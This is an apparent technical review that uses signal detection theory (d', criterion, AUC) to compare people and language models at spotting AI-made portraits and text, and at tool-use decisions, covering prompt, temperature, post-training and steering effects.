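A low rate of change isn't always a good sign. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), a test of models on AI-made videos, warns that steady answers across prompts can come from a lasting preference for one answer. That may explain why claude-opus-4.8, which strongly preferred "AI", changed its answer on only 14.8% of portraits. claude-fable-5 had the lowest rate, 11.4%, with both a strong preference for one answer and high sensitivity.

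Kim and colleagues say that people still judge more consistently than models. Their data can't support this, because no person judged the same portrait twice. People may also change their minds about one face in ten when they see it again.

### The models' stated confidence

The paper's title says that models have not overtaken people's "calibration", by which the researchers mainly mean the position of the criterion. Calibration usually means how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, and by that measure the July leaders did well. gpt-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and claude-fable-5's was 5.7 points too low. Most of the June models were overconfident. The worst was llama-4-maverick, with average confidence of 87.5% and accuracy of 58.3%.

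Because an average can match even if the confidence attached to each answer means little, Kim and colleagues compared confidence in right and wrong answers. Confidence was higher in right answers by 9.3 points for claude-fable-5 and 8.5 points for gpt-5.6-sol, while the difference was within 2 points for most June models. Still, the published figures imply that claude-fable-5 stated an average confidence of about 74% when it called a real photograph fake.

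The researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The best score was 0.070, for claude-fable-5, but a model that was right on the same 183 portraits and stated 92.4% confidence every time would score the same, so that score mostly reflects accuracy. The model gpt-5.6-sol scored 0.073, better than the 0.083 it would get by stating one fixed confidence, so its ratings gave some indication of which answers were right.

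No comparable figures exist for people, because they rated their general confidence only once, on a five-point scale after the test. More confident people tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of .38). This shows that people have some idea of how good they are compared with others, but it doesn't show whether they know which of their answers are wrong.

The models' written reasons were a poor guide to which answers were right. When a model mentioned skin that was too smooth, its accuracy was 24 points above average on AI-made portraits and 78 points below average on real ones. Most of this pattern arose because models that answered "AI" tended to describe the face as too smooth, whether or not it was fake. Among "AI" answers alone, accuracy was only 12 points higher when the model mentioned smoothness.

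### Training on the test portraits, and newer fakes

The training data for some of the models may have included these portraits. The real photographs come from a well-known public collection. All the test images have been available on the experiment's website since August 2025, and the file structure of the public data shows which ones are AI-made.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models have overtaken young adults. They argue that training on the photographs would inflate the models' results and so "strengthen our headline conclusion", but inflated results would weaken it. The argument would work only if they had concluded that models had not overtaken young adults.

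Two results suggest that the models were not just recalling answers. Claude-fable-5 had the highest sensitivity but still got 15 of the public photographs wrong. Also, 15 of the 19 models, including gpt-5.6-sol, were worse at detecting ChatGPT-4o portraits than Imagen 3 portraits, as people were, which would be unlikely if the models had memorised the labels. Neither result rules out some help from training. New photographs and new portraits from the same generators would provide a more direct test.

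The researchers made the AI portraits in July 2025, and some newer generators make fakes that are harder to detect. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six vision-language models judged single images without any labelled examples and caught an average of 50.4% of those made by Gemini 3. The paper describes this hit rate as the boundary of random chance, but it amounts to chance only if the false alarm rate is also one half. If the models called 5% of real photographs fake, their d' would be about 1.7.

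## GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges in a reversed Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used both people and language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much better than people at telling human answers from AI ones. When the older GPT-4 was asked to find the human's answer, it usually picked the AI's.

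The answers came from the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene involving something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding, then explain what a character meant or did. The researchers kept only correct explanations, so judges could not identify an author from a mistake about the story. They made 119 pairs of one human and one GPT-4 answer, and 120 of one human and one GPT-5 answer.

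Each of 3,824 people saw one story with one pair of answers. Some had to pick the human's answer (the human task) and others the AI's (the AI task). They then rated their confidence and explained their choice. GPT-4 did the same for the pairs with GPT-4 answers, and GPT-5 for those with GPT-5 answers, with as many runs as there were people.

### Choosing between two answers

The models that judged portraits saw one image at a time, so they could be biased towards answering "AI" or "real". In the reversed Turing test, every trial paired a human answer with an AI answer, and the judge had to say which was which, a design psychologists call two-alternative forced choice. This removes the bias towards one kind of author, but a judge can still favour the first or second position, as Landy notes people often do.

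Zhao and colleagues treated a trial as a signal trial if the answer the judge had to find (the target) came first, and the response "first" as a "yes". The hit rate is therefore the share of "first" responses when the target came first, and the false alarm rate is the share when it came second. A negative c means the judge leaned towards answering "first". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge who always said "first" would have a d' of zero.

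A forced choice is easier than a yes/no judgement because the judge can compare two pieces of evidence. Suppose the evidence from each answer has a standard deviation of 1, and the target's mean is d' higher than the other answer's. The judge subtracts the second answer's evidence from the first's. The average difference is +d' when the target comes first and −d' when it comes second, so the two means are 2d' apart. If the noise in the two answers is independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √2. Dividing one by the other gives

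forced-choice d' = 2d'/√2 = √2 × yes/no d'

Many researchers therefore divide a forced-choice d' by √2 before reporting it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports a d' of 0.51 for people who were right on 63.6% of two-way choices. The formula gives about that value with the division and about 0.7 without it. Zhao and colleagues do not divide, so their figures are about 40% higher than yes/no values for the same ability.

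The conversion is only approximate. *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* (Langley, 2006) tested the √2 rule in three memory experiments, and the rule failed in all of them. Comparisons between people and models within Zhao and colleagues' study don't depend on the conversion, because both made the same kind of choice.

### Results for people and models

The table gives the published d' and that value divided by √2. The last column gives the share of correct choices, estimated from the published d' and c.

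| AI text | Judge | Had to find | Published d' | Divided by √2 | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | AI | 1.36 | 0.96 | 77% |
| GPT-4 | People | Human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | AI | 0.79 | 0.56 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Human | −1.11 | −0.78 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | People | AI | 0.77 | 0.54 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | People | Human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | AI | 2.09 | 1.48 | 91% |
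| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Human | 2.01 | 1.42 | 90% |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's. As a judge, GPT-4 was worse than people at telling AI answers from human ones, while GPT-5 was far better than people.

GPT-4 was also strongly biased towards the first position, with a c of −0.72 in the AI task and −0.37 in the human task. Those figures imply that in the AI task it said "first" about 94% of the time when the AI's answer came first and about 63% of the time when it came second. GPT-5 had almost no such bias in the AI task (c = 0.02).

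Position bias varies between models and tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the quality of two answers. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, as judges of quality and found a general tendency to favour the first position. GPT-5 may therefore not be neutral on other tasks, even though its criterion was neutral on the stories.

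The published d' values also have a low ceiling, as the scores of people who judged 20 portraits did. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, from only four judgements per order in each task. After the log-linear correction, a perfect score gives rates of .90 and .10, so the highest possible d' for a pair is

d' = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

GPT-5's averages of 2.09 and 2.01 are close to that maximum, and the correction lowers high scores more than low ones. A judge who is right on 91% of forced choices and favors neither position has a yes/no d' of about 1.9, not the 1.48 in the table. The published figures therefore understate GPT-5's lead over people.

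### What a negative d' means

A d' below zero means the judge says "yes" more often to non-signals than to signals. Stanislaw and Todorov say the cause may be sampling error or response confusion, where an observer says "yes" when intending "no". Sampling error can't explain GPT-4's d' of −1.11, because the 95% interval runs from −1.32 to −0.89.

A judge with no information would have a d' of zero. GPT-4 was wrong 72% of the time, so it must have responded to a real difference between human and AI answers. Reversing all its choices in the human task would give a d' of +1.11, almost exactly what people achieved.

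The main clue was length, since GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. Human judges treated longer answers as a sign of AI whether they were asked to find the AI or the human. GPT-4 did so only when asked to find the AI. When asked to find the human, it still tended to choose the longer answer, which was usually GPT-4's. Zhao and colleagues describe this as attaching the clue to the wrong source.

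GPT-4 may not have associated the clue with either the AI or the human. It chose the AI's answer about 65% of the time when asked to pick the AI's and about 72% of the time when asked to pick the human's, so the question made little difference. A judge that simply preferred longer or fuller answers would behave similarly.

Comparing the two tasks can separate such a preference from knowledge of who wrote what. A preference for AI text raises d' in the AI task, where choosing that text is correct, and lowers it in the human task, where choosing it is wrong. If knowledge and preference have additive effects on d', the average of the two d' values measures knowledge, and half their difference measures the preference.

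| AI text | Judge | Knowledge of the source | Preference for the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −0.16 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.05 | 0.04 |

On this reading, GPT-4 had essentially no ability to tell which answers were AI-written, and its positive d' of 0.79 in the AI task resulted mostly from its preference. The AI task alone would have suggested that GPT-4 could recognise AI text moderately well.

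Other studies make the preference explanation plausible. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of the twelve judges they tested chose the longer answer more often than people did. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two texts they had written, and the models tended to pick the one they rated as better. When the other text came from a stronger model, their accuracy fell below chance. Asking GPT-4 which of the two story answers was better would show whether it made the same choices as in the reversed Turing test.

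In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read transcripts of Turing test conversations also scored below chance overall, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Information in the text and its use

If a judge can't tell human answers from AI ones, the answers may contain no information about their source, or the judge may not be using the information that is there. An ordinary Turing test can't distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues call the information in the text "encoding" and the judge's use of it "readout".

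To measure encoding, they trained a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) on 12 features of the answers, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and vocabulary. For each pair of answers, it used the differences in these features to predict which one a human wrote. It was right on 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 text and 92.5% of those with GPT-5 text.

GPT-5's answers were therefore more like people's, but they still contained most of the information that distinguished the two. People used little of it, since they were right on only 56% to 66% of choices. GPT-5 was about as accurate as the classifier, whose accuracy had a 95% interval of 87.5% to 97.5%.

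The classifier had an advantage over the judges because it learned from pairs with known authors, while they received no examples. Its accuracy sets only a lower limit on how much the text reveals about its author, since other features might reveal more. A classifier's failure would therefore not prove that the two kinds of answer were indistinguishable.

Zhao and colleagues then fitted the same kind of model to the judges' choices, to estimate how much weight each feature carried. They compared these weights with the classifier's in two ways. Overlap ignores the signs of the weights, so it is high when a judge relies on the informative features, whichever author the judge links them to. Alignment keeps the signs:

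alignment = Σ(eᵢ × rᵢ)/√(Σeᵢ² × Σrᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the classifier's weight for feature i and rᵢ is the judge's. Alignment is 1 if the judge uses every feature in the right proportion and direction, and −1 if every direction is reversed.

Suppose only two features matter, and positive weights point to a human author. The classifier gives length a weight of −3 and typing errors a weight of +1. A judge with weights of +3 and +1 relies on the two features in the same proportion as the classifier, so overlap is 1. But the judge treats length as a sign of a human author when it actually points to an AI, so alignment is (−9 + 1)/10, or −0.8. GPT-4's results in the human task were similar.

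| AI text | Judge | Overlap: AI task | Overlap: human task | Alignment: AI task | Alignment: human task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | .86 | .82 | .78 | .70 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | .74 | .84 | .57 | −.76 |
| GPT-5 | People | .69 | .57 | .62 | .35 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | .93 | .93 | .92 | .92 |

GPT-4 relied on the informative features about as much as people did, but it used them in the wrong direction. Overlap is well above zero even for unrelated weights, and people's overlap of .57 in the human task could have arisen by chance.

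Length stopped being a useful clue with GPT-5, whose answers differed from people's mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many people still relied on it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest they were using a rule of thumb that had worked for older chatbots. In the AI task, frequent chatbot users gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors and had a higher d', which fits this explanation. But frequent users may also differ from others in other ways, and their advantage did not appear in the human task.

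### How judges explained their choices

The researchers also compared the features that judges mentioned in their explanations with the features that predicted their choices, which they call "meta-readout". Another model, GPT-4o, recorded which features each explanation mentioned and which author each feature supposedly pointed to. Two researchers also coded a tenth of the explanations, and their coding closely matched GPT-4o's.

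For people judging GPT-4 text, the alignment between stated and estimated weights was .64 in the AI task and .62 in the human task. Alignment was only .10 and .18 for GPT-4, and .30 in both tasks for GPT-5. GPT-5 named many of the right features but sometimes got the direction of their effect wrong. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI, but in the model of its choices, detail was associated with human authors.

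That mismatch doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5's explanations were wrong. The regression estimates the effect of detail with the other 11 features held constant. If detailed answers also tend to have dense punctuation, a judge could actually treat detail as evidence of AI while the regression attributes the effect to punctuation and gives detail a coefficient with the opposite sign.

The human figures have a different weakness because each person made only one choice, which is too few to estimate an individual's weights. The researchers instead compared the average explanation with the average pattern of choices. People as a group described the group's behaviour fairly well, but this doesn't show that individuals knew what had guided their own decisions. The conclusion that people have better access to their own judgements than GPT-5 does is therefore less secure than the d' results.

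### Two models, eight stories and thousands of runs

GPT-4 judged GPT-4's answers and GPT-5 judged GPT-5's, so both the judge and the text differed between the two tests. GPT-5's higher score is unlikely to come from easier text, because both people and the classifier did worse on GPT-5's answers than on GPT-4's. But GPT-5 might be especially good at recognising its own style. Having each model judge the other's text would separate these explanations.

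All the answers were about the same eight stories, and the models had no instructions to imitate people. Typing errors were one of the best clues to a human author, so a model that made them on purpose might be much harder to detect. Longer texts would give a judge more evidence, and a live conversation would let the judge ask questions.

GPT-4 made 1,904 judgements and GPT-5 made 1,920, but these are repeated answers from two observers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing one model's responses as if they came from independent participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that this makes confidence intervals too narrow. Zhao and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by resampling pairs of answers instead of single judgements. Their intervals therefore show how much the results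 might change with other answers of the same kind, but not with other models. The intervals may still be too narrow if the results are applied to other stories, because many pairs shared a story and some shared an author.

The human d' also describes a group, because each participant gave only one critical answer. Nartker and colleagues, who pooled single answers in the same way, call such a combined observer a "super subject". Pooling can lower the human d', as with the face reviewers, but probably by far too little to explain GPT-5's lead.

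Newer models are better still. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed 72 models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The documents included news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews, so the ability extends beyond short answers about stories. Desai and colleagues also found little sign that models did better by recognising their own writing.

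On the full collection of documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. These rates give a yes/no d' of about 5.5 and a c of about +0.9, although both depend heavily on that single false alarm. The model therefore applied a strict criterion for calling a text AI-written, which suits a teacher or an editor for whom a false accusation is worse than a miss.

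## Whether a language model's criterion can be moved without changing its sensitivity

An editor who finds a model too quick to call articles AI-written could ask it to be more careful. If the request moves only the criterion, the editor gets fewer false accusations and somewhat more misses. If it also lowers sensitivity, the model becomes worse at telling AI-written articles from human-written ones.

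Signal detection theory predicts that changing the odds or the payoffs will move c without changing d', because neither changes the evidence. Researchers can test this on any observer. If the prediction fails badly for an observer, a d' measured under one set of instructions is a poor guide to that observer's performance under another.

### How people do on the test

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which had more. The signal is a trial with more dots on the right, so a positive c means reluctance to answer "right". On some trials, the researchers told people in a message that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one.

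The best beta is 3 for both messages. If they had appeared together, the two shifts in the best criterion would have been added together, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes. The table shows the results for messages that favoured the left and the average fall in d' for messages favouring either side.

| Message | Median c | Best c (median) | Fall in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
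| Odds, before the dots | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Odds, after the dots | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Points, before the dots | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Points, after the dots | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

People moved their criterion about three-quarters as far as they should have for the stated odds, but only about a third as far as they should have for the points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people care more about being right than about earning the most points. The stated odds were exaggerated, since the favoured side was correct on only 66% of trials, and people moved their criterion slightly too far for the true odds.

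The falls in d' are small but statistically significant, so people pass the test only approximately. One explanation is that a person can't hold a shifted criterion still. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, that variation acts like extra noise in the evidence:

measured d' = d'/√(1 + s²)

With a true d' of 1.5 and an s of 0.5, the measured d' is 1.34. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the criterion varies more the further it is from neutral. This would explain why the people who shifted their criterion most tended to lose the most sensitivity.

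People also fall further short of the best criterion when the evidence is weak, according to *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025). The best c grows as d' shrinks. When non-signals are three times as common as signals, the best c is 0.55 for a d' of 2 but 2.2 for a d' of 0.5. With a d' of 0.5, an observer using the best c would say "yes" on only about 1% of trials. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) raises the possibility that people avoid such extreme criteria because they would have to give the same answer almost every time.

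### Calculating d' from answer probabilities

Language models often give the same answer every time. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, with AI-written text as the signal. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Each model had a base version, trained mainly to predict the next word, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant.

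In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Hit and false alarm rates that close to 0 or 1 reveal little about sensitivity. Laubrock therefore used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers:

evidence = ln P("AI") − ln P("human")

Suppose a model gives "AI" a probability of 5% for every AI-written text and 2% for every human-written one. It would always answer "human", so its hit and false alarm rates would both be zero. But the evidence, measured in log odds, would be −2.9 for the AI texts and −3.9 for the human ones, so a criterion between those values would separate them perfectly.

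Laubrock calculated an AUC from this evidence and converted it to a d'. The criterion c describes a cut-off at zero, where the two answers are equally probable. The nearest human equivalent of this d' is one calculated from confidence ratings. The model's d' can be high even when its written answer is "human" every time and a reader learns nothing about the texts from it.

### Changing the stated share of AI texts

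To shift the criterion, Laubrock added a sentence saying that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written. Six models, two versions, three kinds of text and two orders of the answer options gave 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% sentences.

The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of the 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons.

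The fairest test is the 14 comparisons in which the answers were never that lopsided. The criterion changed reliably in all 14 and d' changed reliably in three, with an average change in d' of 0.10. Chance alone would produce fewer than one reliable change in d' across 14 comparisons, so the models' sensitivity, like people's, stays only approximately constant when the criterion moves.

A weakness of the test was that d' was within 0.25 of zero in 16 of the 36 combinations even without the added sentence. If the sentence had halved the model's sensitivity in those combinations, the drop would have been hard to detect.

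Bayes' rule also gives the size of the ideal shift. Raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% raises the odds of an AI text from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal observer's log-odds should therefore rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Adding the same amount to every text's log-odds leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so d' stays the same.

| Model | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
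|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The base models shifted too little, by between 6% and 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted too much. A shift of 10.93 multiplies the odds by about 56,000, whereas the ideal shift multiplies them by 16. The shift also varied much more from text to text after post-training, so the sentence no longer changed only the criterion.

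This overreaction is partly a matter of scale, because the post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general. It also depended on wording, since the shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

### What further training did to sensitivity

Post-training lowered d' in 14 of 18 comparisons that used the same prompt. The average change across the six models was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For example, Gemma 3 12B's d' on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Some d' values were clearly negative, such as GPT-4's in the reversed Turing test, so these models must have treated signs of human writing as signs of AI.

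The models' internal activity contained information that distinguished the chat messages. Simple classifiers that read this activity separated the messages with a median d' of 1.35, whereas the models' own answers to the same prompt had d' values from −0.81 to 0.28. People who judged the chat messages in a separate experiment had an AUC of .82, or a d' of about 1.3. If that figure comes from averaging many people's ratings, a single reader would do worse. The newspaper segments also came from an experiment with human readers. Neither experiment was part of the test with stated shares, so people and models can be compared on sensitivity but not on how they respond to the same odds.

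Further training can also raise sensitivity. When the task was to recognise true statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training raised d' from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus and from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2. Laubrock then trained the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts labelled as human-written or AI-written. On the newspaper segments, d' was 2.18 after training with correct labels and −0.06 after training with random labels. On the chat messages, d' was lower with correct labels (−0.58) than with random labels (−0.21), because the features that mark AI-written news differ from those that mark AI-written chat.

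### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The model gives each possible word a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If one word scores 2 points more than its only rival, its probability is 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature acts like a criterion. Two post-trained models and one base model, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers in total. The signal is a correct answer, and the evidence is the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The AUC therefore measures how well a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If temperature acted like a criterion, changing it would move c but leave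 the AUC the same.

| Model, on one of two question sets | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | .738 | .809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .620 | .764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | .751 | .857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Both measures changed on both sets of questions. Higher temperatures did not increase the models' knowledge. The base model's accuracy on the table's set fell from 59.2% to 33.6% even as its AUC rose.

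Raising a person's criterion does not change the photographs or dots being judged, but raising the temperature makes the model write different answers. Some of the new answers contain improbable words, and those answers are probably wrong more often and easier to recognise as wrong. The mix of cases has therefore changed, as it did when researchers chose face pairs by an algorithm's scores.

The change in c is also hard to interpret as a decision. The models never accepted or rejected an answer. Cacioli kept the cut-offs on the probability scale fixed across temperatures, so measured c would rise whenever the answers became less probable overall.

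Temperature would not work as a criterion on a yes/no question either. Suppose a model's log-odds for "AI" are always 2 for AI-written texts and −3 for human ones. If the program samples the answer at a T of 1, the hit rate is .88 and the false alarm rate is .05, which gives a d' of 2.85 and a c of 0.25. Raising T to 2 adds noise to the answers, so the rates become .73 and .18, d' falls to 1.52, and c falls to 0.15.

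The variances were unequal in every condition. The slopes of the z-transformed ROC curves were mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The two post-trained models had slopes of about 0.5 to 0.65, further from 1 than the roughly 0.8 typical of human memory. With variances this unequal, a shift in criterion could look like a change in sensitivity if sensitivity is measured with the ordinary d'.

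Cacioli also concludes that post-training mostly shifts the criterion, because d_a, the version of d' that allows for unequal spreads, was similar for the Llama base model (1.45) and the post-trained version (1.39) at T = 1. But AUC fell from .836 to .773, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, so by that measure post-training also lowered sensitivity.

### Deciding whether to act

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a wet one. The signal is an action that brings the situation closer to normal.

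A rule gives each question a score from −3 to +3 for how many steps closer the action brings the situation to normal. If a room is two steps too dry, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves the room five steps too dry and scores −3. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score:

ln(odds of "yes") = a × (score − τ)

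The slope a stands in for d', because a model that distinguishes situations well says "yes" much more often as the score rises. The crossing point τ, the score at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, stands in for the criterion. A positive τ means a bias against acting. τ was well estimated for 21 models, and it was positive for 18 of them.

τ matches c only imperfectly. Across these models, τ was about 3.2 times c/d', so τ moves towards zero as sensitivity improves, even if c stays the same. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half at any score, so τ is an extrapolation.

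The researchers first tried steering, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, steering lowered Mistral-Small-24B's criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13. But the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so the small effect on sensitivity was partly a result of that limit. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, and only four of these passed both comparisons with control patterns.

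They next trained four models to imitate, without steering, their own steered copies. They also trained the original models on the correct answers. The table shows results on questions left out of training.

| Model | a: before | a: imitation | a: correct answers | τ: before | τ: imitation | τ: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
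| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Imitation moved the crossing point without a significant change in slope, although the data were too imprecise to rule out a modest change in slope for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Five outside tests provide stronger evidence that sensitivity changed little, since the AUCs there stayed within about .02 of their earlier values. On these tests, accuracy mostly rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell where the model had been too ready to act.

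Training on correct answers raised the slope in all four models and moved the crossing point close to zero. The steeper slope doesn't explain the whole move, because the product a × τ, the log-odds of answering "no" when the score is zero, fell in every model. The training therefore changed both sensitivity and criterion, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over consistently to the outside tests.

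### One prompt gives one operating point

Small changes in a prompt can move a model's criterion substantially. In Laubrock's test, swapping the order of "human" and "AI" in the question moved c by 0.78 on average. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other.

A model's measured criterion can also reflect a preference for the word "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model would act. If τ is +3 for the usual question and −3 for the reversed one, the model prefers to answer "no" and has no reluctance to act. Four models closely fitted this pattern, and the other 12 were still reluctant to act after the researchers accounted for the word preference.

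Prompts can also affect sensitivity. When Cacioli told models to be cautious, c hardly moved, but d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25. In a pilot test, Laubrock gave four commercial models the chat messages with five different prompts. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages "AI" with any prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave AUCs from .69 to .90 across the prompts. People's AUC was .82, so the model could seem better or worse than people depending on the prompt.

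Testing a model with only one prompt can also give the wrong impression of its bias. Suppose a person has a hit rate of .75 and a false alarm rate of .20, and a model answers the same questions under two prompts.

| Observer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | .75 | .20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Model, first prompt | .60 | .10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Model, second prompt | .85 | .35 | 1.42 | −0.33 |

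With the first prompt, the model looks more cautious than the person, and with the second it looks less cautious, although its sensitivity is about the same. The wide spread of criteria among the vision-language models that judged portraits might also have looked different with another prompt. Researchers comparing bias should therefore try several wordings and both orders of the options, and tell people and models the same odds. People's criteria also depend on their instructions, but testing a group of people with the same instructions at least shows how much individuals vary.

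Someone who can see a model's answer probabilities can change its criterion by adding a constant to the log-odds of one answer. Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples to choose the constant for each test, and this adjustment worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases. Someone who sees only the written answer has to change the prompt instead, and then check whether sensitivity has changed too.
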